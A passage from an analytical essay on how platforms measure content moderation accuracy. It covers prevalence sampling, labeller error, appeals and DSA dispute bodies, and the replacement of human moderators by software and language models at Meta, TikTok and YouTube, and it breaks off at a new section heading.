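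*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook's researchers tried to estimate what share of the items left up by the filters broke each rule. They could get about 1,000 labels a day for each of hundreds of rules, or 30,000 per rule over 30 days. Pooling labels over a longer period might have hidden a sudden rise in violations. For some rules, only about one item in 100,000 was a violation. At that rate, a simple random sample of 30,000 would contain no violations about 74% of the time, and the upper limit on the estimated rate would then be one in 10,000, ten times the true rate.

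Facebook had previously used *bootstrapping*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the items already labelled. If none of those items breaks the rule, none of the new samples will contain a violation, so the method estimates the rate as zero with no uncertainty.

Torabi and colleagues instead sorted items into groups by classifier score and estimated a rate for each. With *K* groups, the estimate is:

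rate in a group = (violations found + 1/*K*) ÷ (items labelled + 2/*K*)

With five groups, 100 clean labels give an estimate of about 0.2% and 5,000 give 0.004%, so a group that people have barely checked keeps a higher estimate. Software then weights the groups by their share of all items and calculates an upper limit. In simulations, this method's ranges contained the true rate much more often than bootstrapped ranges did. Facebook used the upper limits internally and reported them to regulators.

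### Letting the classifier guide the sample

Meta publishes narrow ranges, such as 0.07% to 0.08% for the prevalence of nudity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. If those limits weren't rounded, a simple random sample would need about 1.15 million labels to produce them. Meta needs fewer because it samples more heavily where it expects violations. For instance, if violations are more common in groups than in the main feed, it draws more views from groups and corrects for this afterwards.

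A classifier's scores can guide the sampling in the same way. In this invented example, 0.1% of all views show a violation, and labellers can check 10,000:

| Classifier score | Share of all views | Share that show a violation | Views labelled | Violations expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 9% | 5,000 | 450 |
| Low | 99% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.5 |

About 4.5% of the labelled views show a violation, far more than on the platform as a whole. The platform corrects for this by multiplying each group's violation rate by its share of all views, which gives 0.01 × 9% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.1%. A simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain only about ten violations and have a margin of error of ±0.062 percentage points, compared with ±0.029 for the guided sample.

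Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from violations that the classifier overlooked. About 61% of samples contain no low-scoring violation, and the estimate then comes out at around 0.09%. Each one that labellers find adds 0.02 percentage points. The method is right on average, but the result on a typical day is slightly too low. The posts the sample tends to miss, such as those by drug sellers who call their product "broccoli", are the ones the platform most needs to learn about.

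*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates prevalence every day. A post's chance of entering the sample is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. Pinterest assigns a middling score to posts that have none, and adds a small amount to every score so that no post has a zero chance. When it calculates prevalence, it gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be picked. In three policy areas, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone.

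Relying too heavily on the scores can widen the range. In a simulation, multiplying views by the score narrowed the range by about 46%. Multiplying by the fourth power of the score instead made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because an occasional low-scoring violation then counted for a huge number of views. With a deliberately worsened classifier, the estimates were still right on average, to within 0.3%, but the range was up to 63% wider.

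The estimate becomes biased if the platform excludes low-scoring posts from the sample, doesn't correct the weights, or uses the scores as answers instead of only to choose which posts people label. Torabi and colleagues warn that even small systematic errors in the scores can grow when a platform extrapolates them to billions of items.

### One in ten or fewer than one in a thousand

Platforms also use samples to estimate wrongful removals. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Both figures describe the same errors, first as a share of everything users posted and then as a share of everything Meta removed.

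Meta's counts of mistakes on the two platforms add up to at least 52.7 million. Precision was 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, which implies about 490 million removals, so roughly one in nine was wrong. As a share of all content, using the earlier low estimate of 200 billion pieces, the same mistakes come to one in 3,800. Someone whose post Meta has removed will care about the one-in-nine figure. The one-in-3,800 figure mostly reflects how many harmless posts people share, and it would roughly halve if they shared twice as many and Meta made the same number of mistakes.

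To estimate precision, Meta has people relabel a sample of the content it acted on, again with a third person to settle disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). This takes far fewer labels than measuring prevalence because mistakes are common among removals. A random sample of about 3,500 removals is enough to estimate a precision of 90% to within one percentage point. A platform needs about a hundred times as many labels to find out whether it removes too little.

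The choice of denominator also affects outside studies. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), professional fact-checkers judged random samples of 500 posts per platform in each of four EU countries, with widely viewed posts more likely to be picked. The posts came from October 2025 and concerned five topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* puts the share containing false or misleading information at 25% on TikTok, 15% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram.

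These percentages are much higher than Meta's figures partly because they cover only five topics and exclude posts about everyday subjects such as football, recipes and birthdays. If the five topics made up 2% of Facebook views (an invented share), misinformation about them would account for 0.3% of all views. The fact-checkers could also use a small sample because misinformation was common within those topics. A sample of 2,000 posts would contain only about two examples of a violation with a prevalence of 0.1%.

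In May 2026, Meta (2026) told a committee of British MPs that it couldn't give prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for violations of its own rules. As a partial substitute, it offered data on fake accounts, which can spread false claims. It had acted on about 1.1 billion of them on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and software had found 99.9% of those before anyone reported them. This is another proactive rate, so it doesn't show how many fake accounts Facebook missed. A better measure of that is Meta's estimate of the share of active accounts that are fake, which it makes by having people label a sample of them.

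### When better training raises prevalence

Measured prevalence also depends on the people who label the sample. In the second quarter of 2024, the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed this to better training for labellers and said the platform did not have more violating content. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on Facebook and Instagram, and that of bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases "largely" to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. It gave the same reason for the apparent increase in nudity on Instagram in the following quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%.

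A formula that Dobi and colleagues use shows how this can happen:

measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence)

Here *r* is the share of violations that labellers recognise, and *f* is the share of innocent views they wrongly mark as violations. Suppose the true prevalence of nudity on Instagram was 0.11% throughout and *f* was zero. If training raised *r* from 60% to 90%, measured prevalence would rise from 0.066% to 0.099%, close to the rise Meta reported, and the earlier figures would have been too low. But measured prevalence could rise by much the same amount if labellers began wrongly marking one innocent view in 3,000, in which case the later figures would be too high.

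Meta's explanation is plausible, but the 2025 increases came after it had stopped using its filters to search for less severe violations. If bullying did increase, a change in labelling at the same time would make the increase hard to detect. A platform can separate the two causes by having its newly trained labellers relabel part of an old sample. If they find more violations than the original labellers did, the training explains at least some of the rise.

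Larger samples don't correct for labellers' mistakes. A platform that samples 384,000 views but whose labellers miss a third of violations gets a precise but wrong estimate. The error is probably largest for violations that people find hard to recognise, such as the scams on which Tonneau and colleagues' trained labellers agreed little more than chance would predict.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), notes a related weakness: the people who check a platform's decisions use the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they are checking. If the rulebook is wrong, their measurement will be wrong in the same way.

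One proposal is to use user reports as a partial check. When a platform leaves an item up and then removes it after a report, on the same evidence and under the same rules, it acknowledges that it missed a violation. The number of such removals, minus any that weren't real misses, is therefore a minimum for the total number of misses. If there are 70,000 removals and at most a tenth weren't real misses, the platform missed at least 63,000 violations. This minimum holds even if only a few unusual users report posts, because violations that nobody reports can only add to the total. But the true number may be far higher, so a low count doesn't show that the filters work well.

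### AI as the labeller

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Those reports, published later that year as *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026), give enforcement figures for the first half of 2026. They include the fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook that Meta credited to language models. Meta's overview of the results does not mention how many labels came from AI or how people checked them.

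The drop may be real, but Meta changed how it measures prevalence in the same period. This matters most if similar models both remove violations and measure prevalence. Suppose a model removes every violation it detects, and the platform then uses the same model to label a sample of what remains. Measured prevalence would fall close to zero, however many violations users still saw, because the model can't detect the ones that remain.

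Meta said in March that people would keep measuring the performance of its AI systems, and that it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting the system enforce rules. That comparison covers enforcement decisions, so it doesn't show how accurately AI labels the prevalence sample.

Pinterest has published much more about its checks. Before using a language model to measure a new policy area, it compares the model's results with the majority vote of three people and tests the model on examples labelled by policy experts. Afterwards, people label a random part of each day's sample. Pinterest keeps the labelling model separate from the ones that enforce its rules. If measured prevalence jumps, it reruns the labelling and sends experts the posts that contributed most to the jump. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about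 3.2% of human reviewers' and that labelling cost less than a tenth as much. Pinterest can label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area. It keeps the prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential.

When violations are rare, false alarms distort the measure more than misses do. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a model that wrongly marks just 0.1% of innocent views will produce about as many false violations as real ones. If it also recognises 90% of real violations, it will report a prevalence of 0.19%. A platform that knows both error rates can correct the result:

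true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Estimating those rates still requires people. Suppose this model labels the 384,000 views from the earlier example. It will mark about 729 as violations, of which 345 are real and 384 are false alarms. People can check all 729 in about six hours. The 39 violations the model missed are among the roughly 383,000 views it did not mark. If people check a random 5,000 of those, they will most likely find one or none.

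## Using appeals to check decisions

Appeals cost less than random audits as a way to check decisions. Users, rather than the company, pick out the decisions they think are wrong, and the platform reviews only those again. The drawback is that the decisions users contest may be very different from the ones they accept.

### Four places to complain

Users in the EU can contest a decision in up to four places:

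| Where | Who can use it | Does the ruling bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's internal appeal | the user it restricted, or someone whose notice it rejected | it is the platform's own decision |
| A certified outside dispute body | the same people | no |
| The Oversight Board | people contesting Meta's decisions, if the Board picks their case | yes, for the post in question |
| A national court | anyone with a legal claim | yes |

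Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, users can file an internal appeal against a removal, a demotion, a suspended account or the loss of income from their posts. They have six months to appeal, starting on the day the platform tells them about the decision.

Users can also skip this step and go straight to an outside body, as can people who reported illegal content, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. National regulators had certified eleven of these bodies by September 2026. Platforms must deal with them in good faith but don't have to follow their rulings. Users can go to court at any stage, though few people would sue over one deleted post.

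The Oversight Board hears only a few cases, all about Meta's platforms. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, but its wider recommendations are not, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The Board often picks cases to suit a theme, such as elections in 2024, so the share of cases Meta loses is very weak evidence about its ordinary decisions.

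### Thirty percent of 165 million

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

When a platform reverses 30% of the moderation decisions that users appeal, the error rate across all its decisions could be much lower or much higher. Suppose it removes a million posts, users appeal 100,000 of the removals, and it correctly reverses 30,000. The overall error rate is 3% if the other 900,000 removals were all right and 93% if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the reversals can't narrow the range.

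This bias could make the error rate look too high or too low. If people appeal mainly when they have done nothing wrong, the true rate is far below 30%. It could be above 30% if spammers appeal every removal while ordinary users post again instead of appealing. The number of reversals can also rise because the platform makes its appeal button easier to find, or because it removes more posts by mistake, as YouTube did in 2020 when it relied more on software.

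### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body certified in Ireland, takes disputes about six platforms free of charge. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the disputed post. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default. A default ruling doesn't show that the platform's decision was wrong.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 lists 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 were defaults, decided in the user's favor without a review of the content. The Centre examined the content in the other cases, overturning 1,714 of the platforms' decisions and upholding 1,193. Users therefore won 88% of all cases but only 59% of those decided on the merits. The Centre's first *Transparency Report* (2025) gave a combined figure for defaults and overturned decisions of more than three-quarters.

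The share of cases it could examine depended heavily on the type of dispute:

| Dispute about | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

When a platform leaves a post up, the Centre can judge it from a link sent by the person complaining. When the platform has removed the post, the Centre usually has to ask for a copy. For a suspended account, it requests the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms often reply that they can't find it, or send only the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension cases.

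The 35% therefore covers only the few suspensions that platforms were able and willing to document. If platforms found it easier to produce evidence for clear violations, the rate for the remaining cases would be higher, but the Centre has no way to check this.

Losing by default has little effect on a platform, which pays the dispute body's fee but can leave the account suspended. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, uses figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, to show how much compliance varies. TikTok's handling of the content ended up matching User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with around 13% for Meta's platforms. The paper's authors work at either User Rights or Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in a larger role for outside review.

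User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. That share also falls when defaults are excluded, to 72.1% of the proceedings in which User Rights carried out a substantive legal review.

The Oversight Board has also looked at account bans. In June 2026 it expressed "due process concerns" about how Meta handles them, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). On 2 December it took up the case of an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

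### Who complains about hate speech

Appeals Centre Europe examined 1,433 posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. It disagreed with the platform's decision on 1,006 of them, or 70%. The disagreement rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. Davies presented the results in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* as evidence that platforms systematically fail to enforce their own rules.

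The Centre's decisions are good evidence that platforms left up many posts they should have removed, but a poor measure of how often platforms wrongly reject reports, because many of the disputes came from organisations that look for hate speech. Three of these organisations, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 disputes over posts left up that the Centre decided on the merits. The Centre sided with the Slovak group, digiQ, in 84% of its cases, with the Belgian group in 67% and with the Polish group in 64%.

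These groups know the rules well and can concentrate on posts that clearly break them. An ordinary user may report an opinion they dislike, and a platform would be right to reject the report. The ranking of the platforms is also uncertain, since TikTok's figure may be higher partly because the groups brought stronger cases against it.

The Centre disagreed much less often in misinformation cases, at 31% of 310. So even among people determined enough to go to an outside body, the share of decisions overturned depends on what they complain about.

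Few of these rulings changed anything for the people who complained. The Centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

### What happens when appeals are free

The DSA's outside bodies came partly from a laboratory experiment. In 2018 and 2019, the researchers Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people act out content disputes and found that an external appeal made the platform's decisions more accurate. In their version, the complainant paid a noticeable fee, refunded only if they won, and the ruling was binding.

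The final law changed both conditions. Rulings are not binding, and a body may charge users at most a nominal fee. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that all eleven bodies are now free for users, and that the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins. Users can choose among the bodies, so a body that charges them will lose cases to those that don't. Hungary's body charged users about ten euros until March 2026, when the regulator cut the fee to zero.

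Sullivan and colleagues argue that this encourages quantity over quality. The game supports part of their argument, though it doesn't show how a free system would perform with real users. They also write from the perspective of an industry partnership that works with platforms, and the platforms pay the fees. At ten euros per dispute, an organisation would have to pay €10,000 upfront to contest 1,000 posts, and some valid complaints would never be filed. A fee would also change who complains, so the overturn rate could rise even if the platforms' decisions stayed the same.

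An external study that the Commission published in November 2026 found that the system works but needs better cooperation and clearer rules. It identified problems in five areas, which were fees, eligibility, sharing case information, telling users about the bodies and carrying out rulings. In early December, the Commission asked the public for evidence on how well the DSA's appeal routes and other parts of the law are working, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

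### A minimum number of wrongful removals

Appeals can't give an error rate, but they can show that it is too high. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes that the removal was wrong. The number of wrongful removals must therefore be at least as large as the number of such reversals. Agarwal and colleagues allow for some reversals being mistakes themselves:

wrongful removals ≥ reversals × (1 − share of reversals that were unwarranted)

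In their example, a platform removes a million posts and has promised that no more than 3% of those removals will be wrong. This error budget allows 30,000 mistakes. Users appeal, and the platform reverses 47,000 removals, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless enough of those reversals were unwarranted to bring the total down to 30,000. The break-even share is:

1 − 30,000 ÷ 47,000 = 36.2%

The platform would have to argue that it was wrong to grant more than a third of its successful appeals.

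It doesn't matter here whether the people who appeal are typical, because any wrongful removals among users who didn't appeal can only add to the 47,000. The platform also doesn't have to wait for all the appeals. If every reversal is warranted, it will exceed the budget once about 64% of the 47,000 have arrived.

If the platform doubts its own reversals, it can have reviewers judge a sample of the posts again without knowing how the appeals ended. Checking 100 posts at 30 seconds each takes less than an hour. If 20 of those reversals prove unwarranted, the true share of unwarranted reversals is very probably below 30%, so the platform has still missed its target.

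The paper is theoretical. Its numbers are illustrations, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test the method on any platform's records.

### When the counts don't match

Dividing reversals by removals works only if the reversals come from the removals being counted. Suppose a platform removes a million posts in January and 200,000 in February, and in February reverses 20,000 of the January removals. Dividing those reversals by February's removals would give an error rate of 10%, but the platform has reversed only 2% of January's removals. It has to trace each reversal back to the original decision and count it once.

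The second decision must also rest on the same rule and evidence. If a user explains on appeal that a photograph of a breast comes from a cancer campaign, the moderator may have been right to remove it based on what was visible at the time. A reversal can also be misleading if the platform has since relaxed the rule or restores doubtful posts out of goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely explanation when a platform appears to exceed its budget, so the platform should check for them first.

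A low number of reversals doesn't show that the platform stayed within its error limit. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, at most 2% can be reversed, so reversals can't reveal a breach of a 3% limit, however bad the decisions are. People who appeal less, perhaps because they don't understand the form, also get less protection from the appeals process.

A platform can compare reversals with an audit instead of a target. If a random audit puts the number of wrong removals at no more than 25,000, but the platform has already reversed 30,000, something must be wrong with the audit or the appeal records. The comparison is useful for finding such errors, but it won't reveal that moderation is getting worse. If the audit tracks the decline correctly, its upper limit rises too, and the reversals stay below it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the audit's limit is wrong at most 2.5% of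 the time, reversals will exceed it at most 2.5% of the time, no matter how many removals are wrong.

### The highest possible recall

Posts that a platform removes only after a confirmed user report give a minimum for the violations it missed. That minimum puts a ceiling on its recall:

recall ≤ correct removals ÷ (correct removals + confirmed misses)

In the example, users' reports lead the platform to remove 140,000 posts it had left up. Even if all of its million original removals were correct, its recall could be no higher than 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 reversed removals lowers the maximum to 87.2%. Recall could reach 95% only if more than about 60% of the 140,000 later removals were mistakes.

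This calculation is easier to get wrong than the one for appeals, because it has to include every violating post that any part of the system removed. If a separate filter had correctly removed another two million posts of the same kind, the ceiling would be about 95.5%, and the platform might have met its target after all.

### No target to miss

Both calculations can show that a platform missed its target, but EU law doesn't require platforms to have a target. They have to report their accuracy, precision and recall only after the fact.

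The law also doesn't specify how platforms should calculate accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that it didn't reverse on appeal. It could then raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals, and appeals couldn't be used to check the figure independently because it was calculated from them. Meta's indicator for the first half of 2025, the share of automated actions that it later reversed, came close to this definition.

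Even so, such figures can provide a rough minimum for the error rate. Meta reversed 23.1% of automated actions on ordinary Facebook content in Italian. Assuming the reversals refer to the same actions, more than one in nine of those actions were wrong even if half the reversals were unwarranted. Readers may consider that rate too high, but they can't conclude from it that Meta broke a promise.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms set a target for a precisely defined group of decisions without using appeal results, and publish it in advance. They acknowledge that platforms would be tempted to choose an easy target, and suggest requiring them to publish the one they use internally.

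A target would give platforms more reason to refuse appeals. If the platform in the example granted 25,000 appeals instead of 47,000, its reversals would fall to 2.5% of removals, within the budget, but 22,000 more users would be left with a wrong decision. An outside auditor would therefore need to check rejected appeals as well as successful ones.

Outside dispute bodies already check some of the decisions that platforms uphold on appeal. When they overturn one, that is evidence that the number of reversals on appeal is too low. But some of their cases never went through an internal appeal, and a body that decides about 10,000 disputes a year can check only a tiny part of a system that handles tens of millions of appeals.

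### Mistakes with nobody to report them

People whose posts are wrongly removed can appeal, but there may be nobody to complain about a violation left online. The right to contest a decision to leave a post up helps only after someone has noticed the post and reported it.

Organisations that search for violations reduce this gap. Disputes about content left up made up 39% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible cases, and many came from these organisations. But the organisations can't search private chats, and they tend to look for the kinds of abuse they already know about.

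A platform that judges itself by complaints therefore has a reason to remove too little. Suppose it stops removing 100,000 doubtful posts, of which 70,000 break a rule and 30,000 don't. If a third of the wrongful removals would have been reversed on appeal, it avoids 10,000 reversals. If users report 5% of the violations, it gains 3,500 confirmed misses. It records 6,500 fewer mistakes, even though it has left up 70,000 violations to avoid 30,000 wrongful removals.

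## Replacing moderators with automation

Appeals to YouTube nearly doubled in the spring of 2020, after the pandemic sent many of its moderators home and software took over much of their work. Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March. Both companies published figures for the following quarter, which show the effects of suddenly having far fewer people to review posts.

### YouTube removes more videos

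According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to confirm, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations online, or let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed and accept more mistakes. YouTube chose the second option, accepting lower accuracy especially for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

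More mistakes were likely because reviewers normally cleared millions of videos each quarter that the software had flagged. The table combines removal totals from Tubefilter (2020) with appeal figures from YouTube and from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
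| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos put back after an appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Videos put back per 1,000 removed | about 7 | about 14 |

Users appealed about the same share of removals as before, but won twice as often. If nearly all the successful appeals were justified, at least 14 of every 1,000 removals were wrong, up from 7. The real rate was probably higher, since users left more than 97% of removals unchallenged. They also had less reason to appeal, because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos that no person had reviewed.

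The main benefit of automation was speed. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the removed videos had no views. Removing videos before anyone watches them is ideal when they are harmful, but it also keeps harmless ones from ever reaching an audience.

In September 2020 YouTube brought back more of its human moderators. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that a significant proportion of the extra content removed had broken no rules (quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI*, 2020).

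### Facebook acts on fewer self-harm posts

Facebook's figures both rose and fell. The first two columns come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). The third comes from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020), which also slightly revised Instagram's second-quarter figures.

| Items the company acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
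|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Hate speech removals rose because Facebook had extended its automation to more languages. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that for self-harm and child exploitation, Facebook relied on people both to judge posts and to improve the software that finds copies. A single missed decision could therefore leave many copies up. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen added that reviewers couldn't judge such graphic material at home with their families around. Facebook brought a few people back to the office to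 review the most harmful items first, such as live videos.

The fall in self-harm removals was smaller than it first appeared. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), the company removed some self-harm posts in 2020 under its graphic violence rule, and reclassified them as self-harm only after it regained some reviewers. It had also widened its self-harm rule, which may have inflated the recovery.

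Facebook acted on 1.7 million self-harm items on its main platform in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo Australia (2020). But the number had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, and reviewers went home only in March, so the pandemic can't explain most of the earlier drop.

### What 2020 can and cannot show

The pandemic is useful evidence because neither company chose when to lose its moderators, who left in March 2020 whether or not the software was ready. A platform normally cuts human review where its software already works well, which makes automation look good.

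When moderators were absent, YouTube let software act alone and removed too much, while Facebook and Instagram acted on less content where they still needed a person's decision. A platform that loses reviewers can adjust its thresholds to err towards removing too much or too little, but it will probably make more errors overall.

The figures can't show how many more. YouTube lowered its standards and lost its reviewers at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Facebook was improving its software during the same months, people were spending more time online, and Rosen had no exact figure for how much human review had fallen. By August most reviewers were working again, from home.

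Facebook also lost some of the means of checking its software. It couldn't calculate the prevalence of nudity or graphic violence for the second quarter because it had prioritized removing content over measuring it. It often couldn't offer appeals either. In those cases, users could only register that they disagreed, and staff reviewed these responses in bulk and restored some posts. Meta didn't count such responses as appeals until 2022, so the low number of appeals in 2020 doesn't show that the software was accurate.

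The software was also much weaker than today's, so how often classifiers mistook jokes for threats in 2020 is a poor guide to how often a language model would do so in 2026.

### Language models take over Meta's queue

Meta's current shift toward automation is planned. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that new language models did better than both its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, and that it expected to need less human review over the next few years.

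In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy these systems across its apps once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one company that had supplied moderators. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

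In early tests described in the announcement, the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In one case the software stopped an account takeover by connecting a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer.

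The *Financial Times* reported that language models had taken over about half of all human review requests by June, and that Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the move to about half to 2025, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says only that it had already happened. If the total number of requests stayed the same, going from 50% to 90% would cut the number left for people by four-fifths.

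These are shares of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, and they exclude the much larger number of posts that never enter a queue. When a language model answers a request, no moderator sees the post, so coverage falls even if the company still calls the post "reviewed".

According to the same report, the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to better quality. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that the company had also cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, though not all of them were moderation jobs.

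### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence is that, when enforcing its rules, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than people do and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures in June and repeated them in November, after employees told *The Guardian* that the change was going badly.

The employees said the systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that broke no rule. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one who called the situation "a mess" and described trying to contact teams that no longer existed. It reports that some teams were down to two-thirds or half of their former size. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some were cut by half or two-thirds, which would leave as little as a third of a team.

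Both accounts could be right. Suppose human moderators make 100 mistakes on a set of posts, 70 in widely spoken languages and 30 in smaller ones. If the model makes 45 mistakes in the widely spoken languages and 42 in the smaller ones, it makes 13% fewer overall, but users of the smaller languages face 40% more.

The employees are few and anonymous, and staff who handle complaints hear mostly about failures, so what they describe can't establish an error rate. The same is true of a count by the group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase may reflect the group becoming better known or receiving more reports around elections. Meta denies political bias and says users can appeal.

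Meta's statement doesn't give enough detail for anyone to judge its figures. It doesn't specify which languages and rules the company tested, how many posts it used, or whether it picked them at random. It also doesn't specify who decided the correct answers, or whether the model was compared with hurried contractors or with experts. "13% fewer mistakes" could refer to the number of mistakes or to the share of decisions that were wrong, and these differ if the model also removes more posts.

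The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, so the model may have changed too. Results for Gemini can't be assumed to hold for Muse Spark, or vice versa.

Even taken at face value, 13% is a modest improvement, far below the 60% reduction that Meta reported for sexual solicitation. The gap suggests that the examples in the March announcement were among the best results. The change may still be justified, since software is faster and spares people from violent material. But the improvement could disappear on real posts if the test posts were easier.

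### Fewer moderators in the EU

The companies' Digital Services Act (DSA) reports show how far the number of moderators has fallen in the EU:

| Company | Earlier count | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6,354 (first half of 2024) | 3,738 (first half of 2026) | −41% |
| Meta | about 7,700 (reported March 2026) | about 5,900 (first half of 2026) | −23% |

The number of TikTok moderators in the EU had been rising slightly before the cuts. Kroet reports 6,287 in the last quarter of 2023. By mid-2024, TikTok had fewer moderators for English, French and German but more who weren't assigned to any language. The cuts came between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. TikTok's EU moderation staff has since grown by 64, according to Social Media Today.

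Meta's moderator count fell more recently and much faster. If each moderator opens 720 posts a day, 1,800 fewer moderators would open about 27 million fewer posts a month. Social Media Today suggests that AI may be part of the reason for the drop, which fits Meta's announcement, but the headcount doesn't show why people left or whether the remaining moderators work longer hours.

TikTok also announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The EU count may not include these jobs, since the United Kingdom has left the EU. TikTok says automation already does 97% of its moderation.

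That percentage is a weak argument for cutting staff. It is a share of removals, so it leaves out decisions to keep a post up, which are much of a moderator's work. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what gets past the software. If software removes 97 obvious violations and a person finds three it missed, dismissing that person doesn't help the software find those three.

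### From deciding to measuring

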